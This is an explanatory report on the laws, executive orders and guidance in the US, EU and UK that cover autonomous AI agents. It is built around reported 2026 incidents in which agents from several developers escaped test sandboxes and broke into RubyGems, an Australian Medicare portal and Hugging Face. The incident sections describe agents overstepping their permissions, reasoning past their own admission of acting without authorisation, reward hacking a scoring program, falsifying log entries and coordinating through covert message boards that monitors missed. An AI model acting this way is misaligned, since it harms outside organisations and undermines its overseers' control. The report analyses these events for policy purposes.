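# How the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate the security risks of autonomous AI agents

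## AI agents and the security incidents of 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, fill in spreadsheets and probe computer systems for weaknesses. Because an agent acts on computers directly, its errors can harm people who never chose to use it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each address this risk with a different mix of binding law, guidance and voluntary promises by companies. The rules of all three were tested in 2026, when agents from several leading developers got into the systems of outside organisations, mostly while the developers were training or testing them.

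### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in a message and writes a reply, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent usually runs on the same kind of language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text), but the software around the model turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back in. If someone asks how a town spends its money, a chatbot writes an answer, while an agent might find the council's website, download the accounts, write a program to add up the figures, discover that two tables disagree and look for a third, all before anyone checks on it. The line is blurry in practice, since many chatbots can now search the web. For security, the important difference is how much a system can do between human checks.

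A tool is any software that an agent can operate. Test agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, usually had a command line, the programming language Python, a web browser and a way to install software packages. A permission is something the surrounding system allows the agent to do with its tools, such as change certain files, use certain accounts or reach the internet. An agent can have a browser but no permission to connect outside the company's network, or it can have a password that gives it more access than anyone intended.

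A test environment, or sandbox, is a closed-off computer system in which a developer can let an agent act without affecting anyone else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Developers use sandboxes to test how dangerous a model's abilities are before releasing it. To measure those abilities fully, they switch off some of the safeguards in the customer version. The agent in a sandbox is therefore often less restrained than the product on sale, so safety depends more on the sandbox's isolation.

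### Three kinds of security risk

An attacker can misuse an agent as a tool. In 2025 someone planted malicious versions of Nx, a package for software developers, that used AI command-line tools to steal secrets and wallet information, according to a notice by the security firm Socket that accompanies Gooding (2025), *Follow-up on Malicious Ruby Gems Campaign*.

An outsider can also hijack someone else's agent. Agents read web pages, emails and files as they work, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions that a stranger has hidden in that material. OpenAI gives an example from its own tests. One agent had stopped short of running unauthorised code on another company's system, having reasoned that its task did not cover this. Another agent then posted the word "GO" on a shared message board, with a six-minute deadline. An outside attacker could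 exploit the same weakness, though none was involved in this case.

Finally, an agent can exceed its instructions without anyone prompting it to. OpenAI told one agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, obtained the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way because that way scores well. Most of the 2026 incidents were of this kind, and they are difficult to fit under rules that assume a human culprit.

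### RubyGems, May

On 11 May, large numbers of malicious packages began arriving at RubyGems, the public library of reusable code for the Ruby programming language. Maciej Mensfeld of Mend.io, the firm that secures the site, called it a "major malicious attack", and *RubyGems Suspends New Signups* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that nobody knew who was behind it. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total number of packages nearer 2,000. The packages collected information from UK local government websites that was already public.

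Four months later, on 11 September, the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, attributed the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the group's evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had fetched 49 of the same files as OpenAI agents that had earlier used a little-known German wiki as their own message board. This evidence was circumstantial, but OpenAI then confirmed the incident.

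OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The statement describes the purpose of the tasks but not how the agents carried them out. According to the Nightingale Collective, the agents also gained the ability to run their own code on RubyDoc.info's servers and tried to steal users' access keys. The group understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal incident report with the EU either (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

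### The Australian Medicare statistics portal, June

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports these details, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

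The same documents show long delays in reporting the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, but used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

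The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the government did not at that stage believe the agent had reached personal information. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's response. Of all the incidents, this is perhaps the most instructive about ordinary use, because someone had asked the agent to look up health spending, a task that had nothing to do with hacking.

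### Hugging Face, July

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and data. The agents that broke into it were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a program that protects it.

The problems had begun in May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. An agent in a training run needed a file that it could not reach, and left a note asking for it in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation. By 26 May some of them had also found a way through the store to the internet, and an internal team noticed both developments around then. On 27 June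 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. When the agents' activity caused the store to fail on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, tightened its controls and resumed testing on 7 July.

A new message board appeared the next day. The best account of what followed is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research worked on it for six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended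 to release. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The agents divided up the work. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that the agent that opened the board passed its results to a successor with a larger computing budget, which assigned jobs to others. But Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents often interfered with each other's work.

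Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and announced its part in them on 21 July.

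OpenAI lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the agents' behavior. Wijk and colleagues reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring program worked, in order to fool it. Within hours of the board's appearance, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended route. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents gained nothing.

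"Believed" here refers to what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. That text also shows that agents recognised they were going beyond their assignments. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. These agents had already found the board, often because they were stuck on an impossible task, so they do not represent the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a good deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board.

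There are reasons for some caution about the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and had the right to redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They took no payment other than free use of OpenAI's models. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material, which consisted of about 1,300 very long transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though as far as the investigators could tell, all of these entries were small tests.

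### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement was the first of several. By 31 July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revealed that Claude had broken into three companies during tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access to outside systems, as Muncaster reported. Meta also revealed an incident. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* says that the agents in both companies' tests had internet access by mistake. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a monitor that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment.

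Google was the last lab to disclose an incident, confirming it after *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that Google's Gemini models had broken into the servers of three companies in May. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs without such a disclosure, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). An outside security firm, Irregular, had been testing the models in an environment that it had apparently misconfigured, which gave them access to the open web. Gemini reportedly took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google had learned of the break-ins at the end of July and judged that they did not require public disclosure, The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

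### Security lapses or a new kind of risk?

People who accept these facts still disagree about what they mean. According to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), industry critics blame security lapses by the companies, while others worry that agents could break away and pursue their own agenda.

Several facts support the critics. Kerns attributed the Gemini case to human error, and the mistaken internet access at Anthropic and Meta looks similar. OpenAI staff had an alert more than three weeks before the company understood what was happening, as Axios stressed in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know the significance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but maintains that the safeguards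 in its public products would have caught the behaviour. If so, the failure was running a powerful model without those safeguards.

OpenAI nevertheless calls the affair a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and says it shows that agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This framing may suit OpenAI because it spreads the blame beyond the company, but the view has support elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in her personal opinion, this was a major warning shot and might be the last. METR had also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Google had the best case for blaming human error, but even its security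 executive Heather Adkins said the incidents showed the importance of training models "to behave responsibly", as i24NEWS reported in *Google says Gemini accessed external companies' systems during cybersecurity test* (2026).

A faulty setting explains how an agent could reach a stranger's server, but not why it broke in. In a hacking exercise, an agent ordered to attack practice targets may mistake a real company for one of them. That explanation fails for Hugging Face, where agents noted in their own reasoning that the target was out of bounds. It also fits the Medicare portal poorly, since that agent had no orders to attack anything. The security lapses were real, and they gave room to a tendency in the models that better security would have contained but not removed.

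The published evidence makes it hard to judge how much weight to give ordinary security lapses and how much to give a dangerous tendency in the models. The independent investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public record on the lapses rests largely on the company's own report. The security firm CrowdStrike checked that report's key findings at OpenAI's request. For lawmakers, ordinary lapses call for better safeguards, better monitoring and prompt notice to victims, while a dangerous tendency is also a reason to examine models before a developer uses them internally at scale. Under either explanation, a rule that applies only once a product reaches customers would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

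## Who makes the rules and whom they cover

Jurisdictions use different criteria to determine whether their laws cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In the EU, a company's duties depend on the amount of computation used to train its model and on what its finished system is for. California and New York use both training computation and the developer's revenue. The UK has no law aimed at frontier models, so an organisation's duties there depend mostly on its sector and on laws that apply to any software.

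### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act directly binds companies in every member state and companies elsewhere that place AI on the EU market. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product someone builds around it, with an interface and, for an agent, tools and permissions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law about risky uses of AI in 2021. The Council and the European Parliament, which pass EU laws, added the chapter on general-purpose models before the final text came out in July 2024.

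The EU regulates AI systems mainly according to their use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, but none concerns an agent that breaks into a computer. The next covers high-risk systems, such as safety components in critical infrastructure and software that sorts job applications, and the duties for them start in December 2027 at the earliest. Some lower-risk systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and most software is subject to none. The level depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a very capable agent for office research can rank lower than a simple program that scores CVs.

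For models, the trigger is the amount of computation used in training, which engineers count in basic arithmetic operations. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). A common approximation gives a feel for this figure:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold mainly have to document them and respect copyright. Providers of models above it must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models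 secure.

The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools and are about as close as the Act comes to mentioning agents.

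Training computation is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree first on how to measure danger. But it is a rough guide to what an agent can do. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for its late-2024 model V3 that imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 competed with leading models of its time. The measure also ignores computation after training. At Hugging Face, much of the danger came from the number of agents working at once and their budgets, neither of which counts towards the EU's 10^25 threshold.

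The AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office can also supervise a system if its provider built the underlying model. The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the agents got into Hugging Face. Providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply, which gives them good evidence but no guarantee. The European Parliament note points out this weakness: only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

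### Where an agent falls under the AI Act

The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent can fall under both tracks, one of them or neither. If a company sells a recruitment agent that runs on a frontier model, the model's developer has the systemic-risk duties today, and the company will have high-risk duties from December 2027. A coding agent on the same model falls only under the model track, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. An agent that helps to run a power grid on a small, specialised model falls only under the high-risk rules, because the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. An agent that uses the same small model to tidy files on an office computer falls under neither track.

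The Act's wording leaves it unclear whether a model that stays inside the company is covered. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble adds that the model duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could plausibly argue that these exclusions covered its unreleased model. A regulator could reply that they make little sense for a model whose agents were running code on another company's servers.

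### The United States: presidential orders and two state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI. The federal government has acted mainly through executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. An order can tell agencies to use powers Congress has already granted, but it cannot create new duties for private companies without such powers, and the next president can cancel it. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

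Trump's own orders have relied on cooperation. One from June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finalised in August but had not published by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in their *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Later that month, on the 29th, the White House presented another order, on "super intelligence", together with an agreement with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The agreement marked a change of tone, but the executives who signed it took on no statutory duties.

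A White House task force now has the job of turning this into a policy. In early October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the newly formed group had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The group had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). A charter sets out how a body will work and imposes no requirements on developers.

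In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues report. The binding American rules for frontier developers therefore come from the states.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other changes to the model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties, such as reporting on each new model it releases. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

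The words "or started to" matter a great deal for the 2026 incidents because a company can become a frontier developer under SB 53 without selling anything. An unreleased model is therefore not automatically outside the law. The Californian act is much shorter and less demanding than the EU's, but its scope is clearer on this point.

As of early December 2026, New York's RAISE Act is law, but developers do not have to comply with it until 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the amended act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

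The revenue test spares start-ups and university laboratories the cost of the heavier duties, but it is less suited to addressing security risks. A well-funded young company can train a very large model while earning little, and its agents would be no easier to contain than those of a higher-earning rival.

### Washington against the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. AI companies have pressed Congress to pre-empt state AI laws because they would rather deal with one set of rules than fifty. Opponents answer that Congress would remove the only binding rules without replacing them with anything comparable.

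Early attempts to block state AI laws went badly for the companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome. An executive order can put pressure on states but cannot repeal their laws.

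In June 2026, members of both parties in the House of Representatives put forward a narrower proposal, which would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The draft would pre-empt state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both laws about developers, so a state law on how employers or hospitals use AI might well survive where these two would not.

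The proposal has no effect on either act unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Companies complained of a patchwork of state rules, but that argument for the proposal is weaker now that New York has copied California's thresholds, and a developer that has prepared for one act has done much of the work for the other. Some states are acting without waiting for AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

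### The United Kingdom: old regulators and a new institute

The British government has left AI largely to existing regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law when an AI system handles personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks whether or not they use AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's cross-House Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates their work. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often know less about the risks. A British firm that uses another company's agent may have to answer to a regulator when the agent goes wrong, even if the firm did not train the underlying model and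 cannot inspect it.

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto instead promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech but has not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly against illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not used them by mid-October.

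Britain instead has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before and after release. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, that AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists. But AISI is not a regulator. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model or fix one, or punish a refusal, so the government has to negotiate for access. Narayan said in the same statement that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access to the most powerful models before release.

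The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, is responsible for overall policy and reports directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The government is considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, to address some AI risks.

Ministers have been inconsistent about a frontier AI law. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Around the same time, he said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reason, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), was that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated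 the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owner, and a developer can avoid the problem by buying licences. A rule about training in Britain also does not cover agents developed abroad, as nearly all the important ones are.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave the firmest answer in a BBC interview on 6 December, when he opposed both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. His main worry was that Britain might regulate and then lose access to the best models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, adds that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access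 to American systems if the government creates a new regulator.

This argument about bargaining power has some force. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there, and Britain is a much smaller market. But Reynolds went too far in saying that no single country could pass such a law, since California, a US state, has had its act in force for almost a year. Because many of the companies concerned are based in California, it does have leverage over them that Britain lacks. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which is how the EU reaches American developers.

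### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee had made the case for legislation three weeks earlier. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats.

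The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) starts from the premise that Britain will not get the economic benefits of AI if people do not trust it, and that the incidents with agents have damaged that trust. It praises AISI but says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It then identifies ten gaps in the British framework:

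1. There is no definition of unacceptable harm or of how much risk is too much.
2. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to a model.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what companies claim about safety.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use are too weak.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers need not report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
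8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as downloadable models.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The EU's AI Act already includes several of these powers and duties, such as compulsory incident reports and access to models for officials. The fourth gap is closest to the events of 2026.

The committee does not believe that one law could close all ten gaps, so it proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing AI to cause harm, and an international convention. Targeted rules are easier to enforce but go out of date. A general duty can cover an incident that nobody foresaw, but it leaves developers unsure what they have to do. The committee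 accepts that each approach has limits on its own, and asks the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

A select committee cannot make law, but by convention the government replies to its reports within two months, in this case by mid-January 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave an early indication of the government's position when he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November, in an exchange that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency from developers (including rapid reports of incidents), independent verification and the use of AI for good. These echo the committee's report, as Byrne told him, but Burnham offered them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and did not promise a British law. Reynolds's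 interview six days later suggests that the government accepts much of the committee's diagnosis but rejects compulsory testing, one of the most widely supported remedies. Constantin reports that even the head of MI6 had just called for testing before release to become the norm.

### One agent, three builders

The table shows how the rules apply to an agent that collects figures on health spending from public websites and analyses them for clients, much like the one that got into the Australian Medicare portal. The agent has a web browser, a command line and permission to run its own programs. The table covers three cases, in which a large developer builds the agent on its own frontier model (trained with more than 10^26 operations), a small firm rents that model over the internet, or the small firm downloads a free model the size of DeepSeek's V3.

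| Builder | EU | California, and New York from January 2027 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, own model | Systemic-risk duties for the model; at most transparency duties for the agent | Developer covered | No AI-specific duties; AISI may test the model if the developer agrees |
| Small firm, rented model | Model's developer keeps the systemic-risk duties; firm has at most transparency duties | Model's developer covered, firm not | No AI-specific duties |
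| Small firm, downloaded model | Model's developer has light duties; firm has at most transparency duties | Neither covered | No AI-specific duties |

The agent does the same work in all three cases and could do the same damage to a stranger's server. If the small firm rents the model, the large developer remains responsible for it, but the firm chooses the agent's tools and permissions, which accounts it can use and how often a person checks on it. Those choices largely determine how much harm a misbehaving agent can do, but the frontier laws do not cover the firm. EU law could cover it in two cases. If the firm sold the agent for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, it would have the high-risk duties from December 2027. If it retrained the model using more than a third of the original training computation, it would count as the provider of a new model under the Commission's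 2025 guidelines.

The largest gap in the rules concerns models with downloadable weights (the parameters of a trained model). The EU exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, so the original developer of a downloadable model trained with more than 10^25 operations would face the full duties. But that developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people hold. Some developers may also try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU in their licence terms. In that case, under the same guidelines, a firm that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, so a small company could have the same legal duties as a frontier laboratory.

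## Government access to models before release

American and British officials need the developer's agreement to examine a model before its release. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and access, but the AI Act does not require a developer to wait for the Office's findings before releasing a model. Developers do not formally need government permission to release a general-purpose model in any of the three jurisdictions.

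### The American order of June 2026

The current American procedure comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. The administration had considered giving itself 90 days with each model, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, but the final order allows at most 30.

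Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Developers therefore have to ask whether a model is covered, whereas they can check the EU's computation threshold themselves.

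For developers that choose to take part, the order provides for three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

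The order counts back from a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe this as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and electricity companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed the model over on 27 February would also comply.

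The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but prone to ignoring its instructions would not meet it.

The order gives officials no way to delay a release because of what they find. It expressly states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". To protect developers, the government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk that government staff might misuse or leak a model.

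### A framework that few people have read

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design by 1 August. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished text with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings.

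They described the framework's contents to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. The government has to store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.

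Access to a nearly finished model gives officials a good idea of what the public will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. Earlier access would be more useful for assessing the risks that agents pose during training and testing.

The framework excludes models with downloadable weights. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall such a model after its release. Staff from the chip-maker Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions open models, took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Their participation does not show that Nvidia asked for the exclusion.

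Even the companies that the White House consulted have had trouble following the rules closely. They had commented on a draft but were essentially relying on memory afterwards, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Companies that the White House did not consult know even less. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that these companies may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

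Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

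Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small blog, describes the list that the government sent on 30 October. It contains 30 records, totalling 60 pages, all of which the government withheld. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged or internal government documents.

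Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. The case for withholding the seven pages on how companies take part is weaker, especially since the White House has already shown them to several companies. Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order doesn't give it that power, but outsiders can't check whether officials are following the order while the framework is secret.

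A developer can refuse to take part without breaking any rule, but according to Mondaq, participation will probably be close to compulsory in practice, because a refusal could bring national security scrutiny and damage the company's reputation. The government also has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the overall result a de facto licensing system.

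### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US government also gets access to models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests them for the Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

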